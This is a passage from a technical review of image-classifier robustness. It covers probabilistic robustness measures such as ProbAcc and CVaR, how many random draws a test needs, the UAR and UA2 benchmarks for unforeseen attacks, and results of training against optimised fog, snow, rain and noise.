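Even at q = 1,000, the ordinary network's loss is far below its loss under PGD. One reason is that a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If the harmful noise requires every value to lie in one particular half of its range, its probability is 2⁻³⁰⁷², and at q = 1,000 it contributes only about 12% of its loss to the measure. The measure gets closer to the highest loss when a corruption has few variables. For random flips, rotations, scaling and cropping, the ordinary network's measure was 4.889 at q = 1,000, and the highest loss found was 5.625.

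The main drawback is that q has no practical meaning. Someone who can tolerate one failure in 100 foggy pictures cannot tell which q to use.

### Allowing a small share of failures

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, replace q with a tolerance ρ, the share of random perturbations that may cause an error. An image passes if the classifier is right under at least 1 − ρ of them. The score, which they call ProbAcc, is the share of images that pass:

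$$\mathrm{ProbAcc}(\rho) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbf{1}\big\{\mathbb{P}_{\delta}\big(f(A(x,\delta))=y\big) \ge 1-\rho\big\}\Big]$$

In the three-pixel fog example, one random draw in 24, or 4.2%, caused an error, so that image passes at ρ = 5% and fails at ρ = 1%.

At ρ = 0, an image passes only if its failure rate is zero, so ProbAcc is nearly the same as worst-case accuracy. Average-case accuracy is the mean of ProbAcc over all ρ from 0 to 1, because an image with failure rate r passes whenever ρ is at least r, which covers a share 1 − r of the range.

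A graph of ProbAcc against ρ can therefore distinguish models with the same average accuracy. Both classifiers in the earlier example with 20 fog patterns had 95% average accuracy. The first failed on every image under one pattern, so its ProbAcc is 0% when ρ is below 5% and 100% when ρ is 5% or higher. The second failed on the same five images under every pattern, so its ProbAcc is 95% at every ρ below 100%.

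ProbAcc counts failures but ignores the size of the loss. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average loss over the worst share of draws. If the loss is 10 under one fog pattern in 100 and 0.1 under the rest, the average is 10 over the worst 1% of draws, 2.08 over the worst 5%, and 0.20 over all of them. Robey and colleagues train networks to reduce CVaR because ProbAcc itself is hard to optimise. They compared this method with others on CIFAR-10, using uniform noise of up to 8/255:

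| Training | Clean | Average in noise | ρ = 10% | ρ = 5% | ρ = 1% | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 91.31% | 86.35% | 84.20% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial | 84.38% | 84.15% | 83.18% | 82.90% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| CVaR | 93.82% | 93.77% | 91.45% | 90.63% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The ordinary network scores higher than the adversarially trained one at ρ = 5% and lower at ρ = 1%. The CVaR-trained network scores highest at all three tolerances. At ρ = 1%, it beats the next-best method, another form of adversarial training, by 5.65 points, although Robey and colleagues report a lead of more than six. On two sets of digit images, its lead at ρ = 1% is under two points.

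A network with a high ProbAcc can still be vulnerable to an attacker. The CVaR-trained network has a ProbAcc of 88.55% at ρ = 1%, but PGD reduces its accuracy to 0.71%.

### Why a tiny ρ can still be far from the worst case

Robey and colleagues' analysis of linear classifiers helps explain this gap. Suppose δ has d variables and is uniformly distributed among all changes with an L2 length of at most ε. The worst change moves the image a distance ε towards the decision boundary. In all but a share ρ of random draws, the movement in that direction is at most about

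$$v_\rho \approx \frac{\varepsilon\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\rho)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function.

For pixel noise on a 224 × 224 colour image, this distance is 0.6% of ε when ρ is 1%, and only 1.2% of ε when ρ is one in a million. Making ρ smaller therefore barely brings the test closer to the worst case.

The gap should be smaller for corruptions with fewer latent variables. If the classifier's score were linear in the 162 variables of one Perlin-noise layer, the distance at ρ = 1% would be about 18% of ε. ProbAcc may therefore be more informative for smooth fog than for pixel noise, but this needs testing on real networks.

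### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 training methods on 229 models and seven datasets. It uses uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise, but no fog, blur or snow. It reports ProbAcc and also the average share of noisy copies that a model classifies correctly, which it calls "probabilistic robustness". This is a form of average-case accuracy, so of the two measures only ProbAcc lies between the average and the worst case.

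*PRBench* concludes that adversarial training usually improves probabilistic robustness "for free". However, its scores include only images that the model classifies correctly without noise. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives the approximate share of all images that pass. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ρ = 1%, with noise of up to 0.03:

| Training | Clean accuracy | ProbAcc, correctly classified images | ProbAcc, all images (product) |
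|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 89.82% | about 85% |
| With uniform noise | 94.17% | 94.90% | about 89% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 98.01% | about 82% |

The adversarially trained network scores best on the images it already gets right, but worst over all images. *PRBench* leaves out the other images, arguing that giving the same wrong answer every time is not robustness. But Robey and colleagues' formula requires the correct label, so a consistent wrong answer already counts as a failure.

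With stronger noise, adversarial training does better on both measures. At a noise level of 0.12, nearly four times the limit used in training, the adversarially trained network's average accuracy over all images is about 80%, compared with 66% for the noise-trained network and 45% for the ordinary one.

*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026), a small study that includes blur, applies the same protocol to microscope images of bowel tissue. A ResNet-18 with 90.68% clean accuracy scored 66.03% under defocus blur and 40.20% under motion blur. A ResNet-50 scored 72.32% and 40.74%. These scores appear to be averages rather than ProbAcc, so they give little information about rare failures. The study does not cover fog or snow, and neither does any other known benchmark of probabilistic robustness.

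### The answer depends on the assumed distribution

The 4.2% failure rate in the three-pixel example assumes that the fog on each pixel is independent and uniform between 0 and 0.3. If the fog has the same random thickness on all three pixels, the classifier never fails and the image passes at every ρ. If the first pixel shows a nearby object that the fog never covers, the classifier fails in one draw out of four, and the image does not pass even at ρ = 10%. The limits on the fog are the same in all three cases, and so is the classifier's worst case over the full set.

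*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes searching for the most harmful distribution within an allowed set. If the set contains only the three fog distributions above, the third is the most harmful, so the image's robustness is 75%. The paper's result for noise cannot exceed the average accuracy under any distribution in the set or fall below worst-case accuracy.

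Wang and colleagues search over mixtures of Gaussian distributions, using gradients to adjust the centres, spreads and weights. A small network can also choose these settings separately for each image. Rusak and colleagues used a similar idea to learn noise, but its distribution had to be the same for every pixel.

This approach still requires choosing which distributions to allow. If the set includes a distribution that always produces the most harmful fog for each image, the measure becomes worst-case accuracy. A set that is too narrow may leave out the distribution that real weather follows.

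### How many random draws a test needs

If a corruption causes an error with probability r, the chance of seeing no error in n independent draws is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on r is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-r)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad r \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A researcher needs 299 draws without an error to show with 95% confidence that one image's failure rate is below 1%. A limit of one in 10,000 requires about 30,000 such draws, and one in a million requires about three million. Checking even the 1% limit for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images requires about 15 million runs of the classifier.

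*PRBench* and Robey and colleagues' test on handwritten digits both use 100 draws per image. That is too few to establish that a particular image passes at ρ = 1%, because even with no errors in 100 draws, the upper limit on the error rate is about 3%.

A sample of 100 draws can also give the wrong result in either direction. If a test compares the share of observed failures with ρ, the three-pixel image would wrongly pass at ρ = 1% about 8% of the time, and wrongly fail at ρ = 5% about 24% of the time. Some of these mistakes cancel out over a large set of images, but only more draws reliably reduce them for a single image.

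For very rare failures, Wang and colleagues point to an estimator that Stefan Webb and colleagues (2019) based on multi-level splitting, a method that Kahn and Harris published in 1951. Multi-level splitting breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. To estimate a probability of one in a million, it could set six rising thresholds for the loss, so that about a tenth of the samples that reach one threshold also reach the next. This takes far fewer than three million draws. But the later samples are generated from the earlier ones, so they are not independent and the 3/n limit does not apply.

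## Does training against optimised corruptions make models more robust?

Training against an optimised corruption usually makes a model much more robust to that corruption, but protects it less reliably against others. The two effects need separate tests, because testing a model on optimised fog after training it on optimised fog doesn't show how well it handles other corruptions. Such training may also improve robustness to ordinary random corruptions, but there it should be compared with training on random examples, which takes much less computation.

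### UAR and mUAR

Accuracy under attack does not show how much better a model could have done, because some attacks are harder to withstand than others. In versions 1 and 2 of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues therefore compare each model with a specialist, a model that trained on the same attack as the one in the test. The adversarial training accuracy, ATA(A, ε), is the best accuracy that any specialist achieved against attack A at distortion size ε. The unforeseen attack robustness (UAR) of a model M is

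$$\mathrm{UAR}(A,M) = 100\cdot\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

The six distortion sizes range from one that specialists handle easily to one that defeats them or makes the picture hard for people to recognise. A score of 100 means the model does as well as the specialists. Reusing the published ATA values saves researchers a lot of computing. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, one adversarial training run took at least 192 GPU hours, while one evaluation took about an hour.

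Like the mCE, UAR is a ratio. It divides a model's average accuracy by that of the specialists and is expressed as a percentage. The specialists average 74.9% accuracy over the six Fog sizes and 59.4% over the six JPEG sizes, so a UAR of 50 means an average accuracy of about 37% under Fog and 30% under JPEG.

The ATA values also measure how well training on the tested corruption can work. At the largest distortion size, the best model trained on each corruption was 64.7% accurate under Fog and 41.2% under Snow, but 1.1% under JPEG. The Fog and Snow figures may be too high, since the team was not confident that PGD finds the worst case for either.

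Version 2 adds the mean UAR (mUAR), an average over six test attacks: L1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor. The L∞ and L2 attacks remain available for training. An ordinary ResNet-50 on the 100-class subset had an mUAR of 14.0, and L2 adversarial training raised it to 50.7. The L2-trained model was therefore about half as accurate as the specialists, although it had not been trained on any of the six attacks.

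AugMix, which uses random augmentation and no attack, raised a ResNet-50's mUAR by 10 points, from 13.2 to 23.2. L2 training raised mUAR by almost 37 points, from 14.0 to 50.7, although the scores are not directly comparable because the AugMix model and its baseline were trained on the full ImageNet. In version 4, AugMix raised UA2 by only 1.9 points. One likely reason is that mUAR includes very weak distortions, against which a little extra robustness lets a model classify many more images correctly, while UA2 uses a single, stronger distortion size for each attack.

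### Why training on more attacks did not solve the problem

An average such as mUAR can hide large differences between attacks. In version 1, only training on Fog gave a high score against Fog. Training against L∞ changes made models less accurate under L1 attacks, which limit the sum of all pixel changes.

Joint adversarial training is a possible remedy when training on one attack does not protect against the rest. The program attacks each training image in two ways and updates the model on whichever result has the higher loss. Joint L∞ and L2 training reached an mUAR of 50.9, only 0.2 points above L2 training alone, and took twice the computation.

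Less similar pairs of attacks caused a different problem. Version 1 gives these accuracies for training against L∞ changes of up to 8 (on the scale from 0 to 255) and elastic warping of up to 4 pixels:

| Training | L∞, training images | L∞, new images | Elastic, training images | Elastic, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 81% | 74% | – | – |
| Elastic only | – | – | 88% | 76% |
| Both, first random seed | 90% | 35% | 89% | 74% |
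| Both, second random seed | 89% | 47% | 90% | 44% |

The jointly trained models overfitted, doing very well on attacked training images but much worse on attacked images they had not seen. The random seed alone changed their accuracy under Elastic by 30 points. Joint training worked for small distortions, though slightly less well than training on each attack separately. A larger network, ResNet-101, helped a little but still overfitted.

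In version 2, adding an attack to the training made a model less robust, even to the added attack. A model trained against strong L1 attacks had a UAR of 87 against L1 and 59 against L∞. When the team added L∞ attacks to the training, the scores fell to 62 and 44.

### How much of the gain on UA2 is real transfer?

Version 4 replaces mUAR with UA2. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline, because it gave a ResNet-50 a higher UA2 than L∞ training did (13.9% compared with 10.0%). The results for single attacks give a different impression:

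| Attack on ResNet-50 | Ordinary training | L2 training, ε = 5 | L∞ training, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.0% | 39.7% | 6.9% |
| Wood | 6.3% | 19.4% | 23.9% |
| Snow | 0.1% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| Glitch | 0.4% | 12.2% | 14.4% |
| Elastic | 4.4% | 11.9% | 11.8% |
| Pixel | 0.3% | 9.7% | 5.2% |
| Gabor | 0.9% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Kaleidoscope | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Mean without JPEG | 1.8% | 10.2% | 10.4% |

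L2 training leads only because of its results on JPEG, which closely resembles a pixel attack. On the other seven attacks, the two methods are about equal. Both also improve robustness to corruptions that look nothing like small pixel changes. For example, accuracy under optimised snow rises from 0.1% to more than 15%. But neither gives any useful protection against Kaleidoscope's polygons.

The gains also came with lower clean accuracy. With a weaker limit of ε = 1, L2 adversarial training gave a UA2 of 6.4% and a clean accuracy of 69.1%. CutMix is a random augmentation that pastes a patch of one training image into another. It takes little compute and involves no attack, yet it gave a similarly modest UA2 of about 6% and a clean accuracy of 78.6%, nearly ten points higher.

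### Combinations with augmentation and extra data

Kaufmann and colleagues tried several other training methods on CIFAR-10, using a version of their benchmark for its small images. PixMix blends training images with unrelated pictures such as fractals. Meta Noise Generation trains a second network to produce perturbations that prepare the classifier for several kinds of Lp attack at once. The team also tried ordinary adversarial training on 50 million images generated by a diffusion model, a thousand times as many as CIFAR-10 contains.

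| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8% | 7.4% |
| PixMix only (a different network) | 95.1% | 15.0% |
| L∞, 4/255 | 89.3% | 37.3% |
| L∞, 4/255, with PixMix | 91.4% | 45.1% |
| L∞, 8/255 | 84.3% | 41.4% |
| L∞, 8/255, with PixMix | 87.1% | 47.4% |
| L2, ε = 1 | 82.3% | 45.8% |
| Meta Noise Generation | 88.9% | 51.1% |
| L2, ε = 0.5, with generated images | 95.2% | 51.2% |
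| L∞, 4/255, with generated images | 92.4% | 51.5% |

Adding PixMix to L∞ training improved both clean accuracy and UA2, although most methods that raise one lower the other.

In the main text of version 4, Meta Noise Generation is reported to improve on the best Lp baseline, from 21.4% to 51.1%. However, the 21.4% is for an L2-trained model, and the same comparison includes an L∞-trained model at 39.8%, so the gain there is 11.3 points, the figure given in the appendix. The L2 model is also an odd baseline. It was supposedly trained at ε = 2, but its clean accuracy is 95.5%, far above the 82.3% of the model trained at ε = 1, although training at a larger ε normally lowers clean accuracy. Meta Noise Generation gains 5.3 points over the ε = 1 model.

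Plain adversarial training with generated images matched Meta Noise Generation on UA2 and was more accurate on clean images. On CIFAR-10, more data therefore improved robustness to unforeseen attacks as much as a specialised method did. None of these methods had been tested in version 4 at the scale of the full ImageNet, where the images are larger and adversarial training takes far more compute.

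### Perceptual adversarial training

Lp distance is a poor measure of how different two pictures look to a person. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) instead limits the distance between an image classifier's internal activations for the clean and attacked pictures. This distance roughly follows human judgements of similarity, so the attack can use warping, colour shifts and other changes that an Lp limit would exclude.

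Version 4 compares PAT with Lp training for ResNet-50s on the 100-class subset:

| Training | Clean | UA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.7% | 3.2% |
| L∞, 8/255 | 79.7% | 17.5% |
| L2, 4800/255 | 71.6% | 25.0% |
| PAT | 75.0% | 26.2% |
| PAT with variation regularisation | 69.4% | 29.5% |

The main text again uses a lower baseline than the detailed results. It describes PAT as improving UA2 from 22.6% to 26.2%, but the L2-trained model scored 25.0%. PAT leads that model by only 1.2 points in UA2, although its clean accuracy is also 3.4 points higher.

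### Variation regularisation

The last row adds a method from *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022), which also formally defines "unforeseen". Under this definition, an attack is unforeseen if its perturbation set T strictly contains the set S used in training. For example, an L∞ attack at 12/255 is unforeseen for a model trained at 8/255. The definition is narrower than the one in version 4, where an unforeseen attack may have a perturbation set that hardly overlaps with the training attack's.

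Let h(x) be the list of features that a network computes from an image, and let the variation be the greatest distance between the features of any two images in a perturbation set, averaged over clean images:

$$V(h,S) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in S_x}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2\Big]$$

Suppose that moving the features by a distance v changes the loss by at most Kv, for some constant K. Then the average worst-case loss on the larger set T exceeds the loss on S by at most K · V(h, T), which is small if the features can move only a short distance.

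A developer cannot compute V(h, T) without knowing T, so Dai and colleagues reduce the variation on S and rely on a link between variation on S and variation on T. They prove this link for linear features under certain Lp attacks. For neural networks they only measured it, finding that low variation on S went with low variation on larger Lp sets across 315 ResNet-18 checkpoints. A model trained only on clean images can have no such guarantee, because S then contains only the original image and the variation on S is zero for every network.

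The training objective adds the variation to the usual adversarial loss:

$$\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{x'\in S_{x_i}}\ell(f(x'),y_i) + \lambda\max_{x',x''\in S_{x_i}}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2\Big]$$

In the main experiments, h is the list of raw scores for the classes. For example, if two attacked versions of an image have scores of (4, 1) and (2, 3), the distance between those scores is √8, or about 2.8. With λ = 0.5, the penalty is 1.4, even if the first version is the one PGD found less harmful. PGD also searches for the pair of images, which slows training.

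The table gives results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. For "own attack and warping", the model must classify an image correctly under both the training attack and the warping attack from which Elastic was adapted. For "all attacks", it must also classify the image correctly under stronger L∞ and L2 attacks and a recolouring attack.

| Training | Clean | Own attack | Own attack and warping | All attacks |
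|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 88.49% | 66.65% | 0.76% | 0.33% |
| L2 with penalty | 85.21% | 67.38% | 34.40% | 11.77% |
| L∞ | 82.83% | 47.47% | 4.38% | 2.48% |
| L∞ with penalty | 72.91% | 48.84% | 18.62% | 12.59% |

The penalty hardly changes robustness to the attack used in training but greatly improves resistance to warping, which the training never included. It also lowers the L∞ model's clean accuracy by almost ten points. Dai and colleagues suggest that the penalty makes the boundaries between classes too smooth to fit some images. They also acknowledge that their bound can be loose and may predict the loss under a new attack poorly.

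### Training on the most harmful noise

All the scores so far in this section come from optimised attacks. Rusak and colleagues instead used optimisation during training, then tested on ImageNet-C to see whether it improves average-case robustness. Ordinary L∞ adversarial training had lowered ImageNet-C accuracy by about ten points, so they constrained the attack much more tightly.

Their adversarial noise training uses the small noise-generating network described earlier. With parameters θ for the classifier and φ for the generator, the objective is

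$$\min_\theta\ \max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big]$$

The maximum is now outside the average over images, so the attacker chooses one noise distribution for the whole dataset. In the basic version, the noise is again independent for each pixel, and its total L2 size is always the same.

Training alternates between the classifier and the generator. In each training batch, half the images are clean, 30% have noise from the current generator, and 20% have noise from earlier generators, so that the classifier does not forget patterns it has learned to handle. A new generator is occasionally trained from scratch in case the old one has got stuck. Without the noise from earlier generators, ImageNet-C accuracy was about two points lower.

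Rusak and colleagues compared this method with training on ordinary Gaussian noise at a carefully tuned level. All the models below are ResNet-50s. The last column leaves out ImageNet-C's three noise types, since noise training prepares a model for those directly.

| Training | Clean | ImageNet-C, all 15 types | ImageNet-C, 12 other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% |
| Random Gaussian noise | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% |
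| Optimised noise, independent pixels | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
| Optimised noise, 3 × 3 patches | 76.1% | 50.4% | 47.0% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% |
| Optimised noise, 3 × 3 patches, and stylised images | 74.1% | 52.6% | 50.6% |

Most of the improvement comes from training on random noise, which raises accuracy across all 15 corruption types by 10.2 points. Optimising the noise distribution adds another 1.7. On the 12 types that aren't noise, optimisation adds only 0.6 points, and AugMix does better than either kind of noise training. The best result comes from adding stylised images to the training data, which keep the shapes in a photograph but change its textures.

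Optimising the training noise made a much larger difference to robustness against noise itself. The median L2 size of Gaussian noise needed to cause an error was 39.0 for the ordinary model, 74.8 after Gaussian training and 136.7 after adversarial noise training. Against newly optimised noise, the figures were 15.7, 31.8 and 95.4.

Adversarial noise training did little against pixel attacks tailored to each image. Under a very weak L∞ attack, which could change each pixel value by at most about a quarter of one brightness step, it raised accuracy from 18.1% to 28.6%, compared with 58.5% for a model with ordinary adversarial training.

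### Random or optimised snow and rain?

A more direct comparison would use the same set of corruptions for every model and change only how the training program picks from it. *From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) does this for traffic signs. It uses CURE-TSR, a dataset with 14 types of sign, with the images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. A generative model G(x, z) adds snow or rain to a clean image x, and the latent variables z determine how the snow or rain looks, much as in the learned perturbation sets proposed by Locus Lab.

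The team chose z by taking one random draw, taking the most harmful of ten random draws, or running ten steps of PGD. There were also two hybrid methods, one starting PGD from a random draw and the other from the most harmful of ten. The table gives average accuracy over five training runs, on fixed test images with the most severe snow or rain. The generator-based models were trained on severe corruptions.

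| Training | Search per image | Severe snow | Severe rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | none | below 70% | 57.9% |
| L∞ adversarial training | 10 gradient steps | below 70% | 54.0% |
| AugMix | none | about 55% | 29.7% |
| Random snow or rain | 1 draw | 76.1% | 59.2% |
| Worst of 10 draws | 10 draws | 76.2% | 59.5% |
| PGD on z | 10 gradient steps | 75.8% | 62.8% |
| Worst of 10 draws, then PGD | 10 draws and 10 gradient steps | not stated | 60.1% |

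AugMix and L∞ training are at a disadvantage here because neither included snow or rain. The comparison between random draws and PGD is fairer because both use the same generator. Optimisation brought no benefit for snow but added 3.6 points for rain, where the hybrid used more compute than PGD alone and did worse.

The severity of the training images mattered more than the search method. Training on mild rain instead raised accuracy in severe rain to 66.1% with random draws and 70.2% with PGD. The cause is unclear, but the generator's severe rain may hide so much of the sign that the model learns little from it. With snow, training on severe examples worked better.

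Martínez-Martínez and colleagues conclude that random draws are about as good as PGD with a fraction of the computation, "without incurring a statistically significant drop in performance". Three of their four tests support this. The exception is accuracy in rain, where the best PGD model led the best random model by 4.1 points (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 7.2). The p-value of 0.016 would narrowly miss the threshold after a standard correction for four tests, so the advantage is plausible but not firmly established.

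The other three tests include both calibration comparisons, which measure how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In severe rain, the PGD-trained model's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 20.6 percentage points, compared with more than 30 for the model trained on clean images. Training on random rain reduced this gap by a similar amount.

The study used one dataset, two kinds of weather and a network with just four layers. Its results also cover only average-case robustness, since nobody attacked the trained models with optimised snow. PGD training might have a larger advantage against such attacks, as it did in Rusak and colleagues' tests with optimised noise.

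### Why the test attacks must stay out of training

Version 2 advises researchers not to train on its six test attacks, and version 4 makes this a condition for the UA2 score. Otherwise, a developer could train on all eight UA2 attacks and get a high score without making the model any more robust to other attacks.

A specialist's UAR on its own attack is close to 100 almost by definition, since the scale is based on specialists. In version 2, a model trained on strong elastic warping had a UAR of 91 against Elastic but 31 against L∞. If Elastic were the only test, this model would appear almost fully robust.

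The rule is hard to apply when permitted training resembles the test attacks. PAT never uses the UA2 attacks, but its perceptual limit allows some of the same warping and colour changes. Some of version 4's eleven extra attacks, which developers may use for tuning, also resemble the test attacks. Whirlpool bends the image, as Elastic does, and Polkadot covers it with coloured shapes, as Kaleidoscope does. Developers could tune a model on these attacks without breaking the rule, and it would still have an advantage over a model that hadn't been trained on anything similar. Results for each attack, together with a list of what the model was trained on, make such overlaps easier to spot than a single score does.

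Developers who know which corruption to expect can sensibly train on it. For example, a system that reads traffic signs will have to work in snow, so they can train it on snow images. They should then test it on snow images held out from training, and count the result as robustness to snow rather than to unforeseen corruptions.
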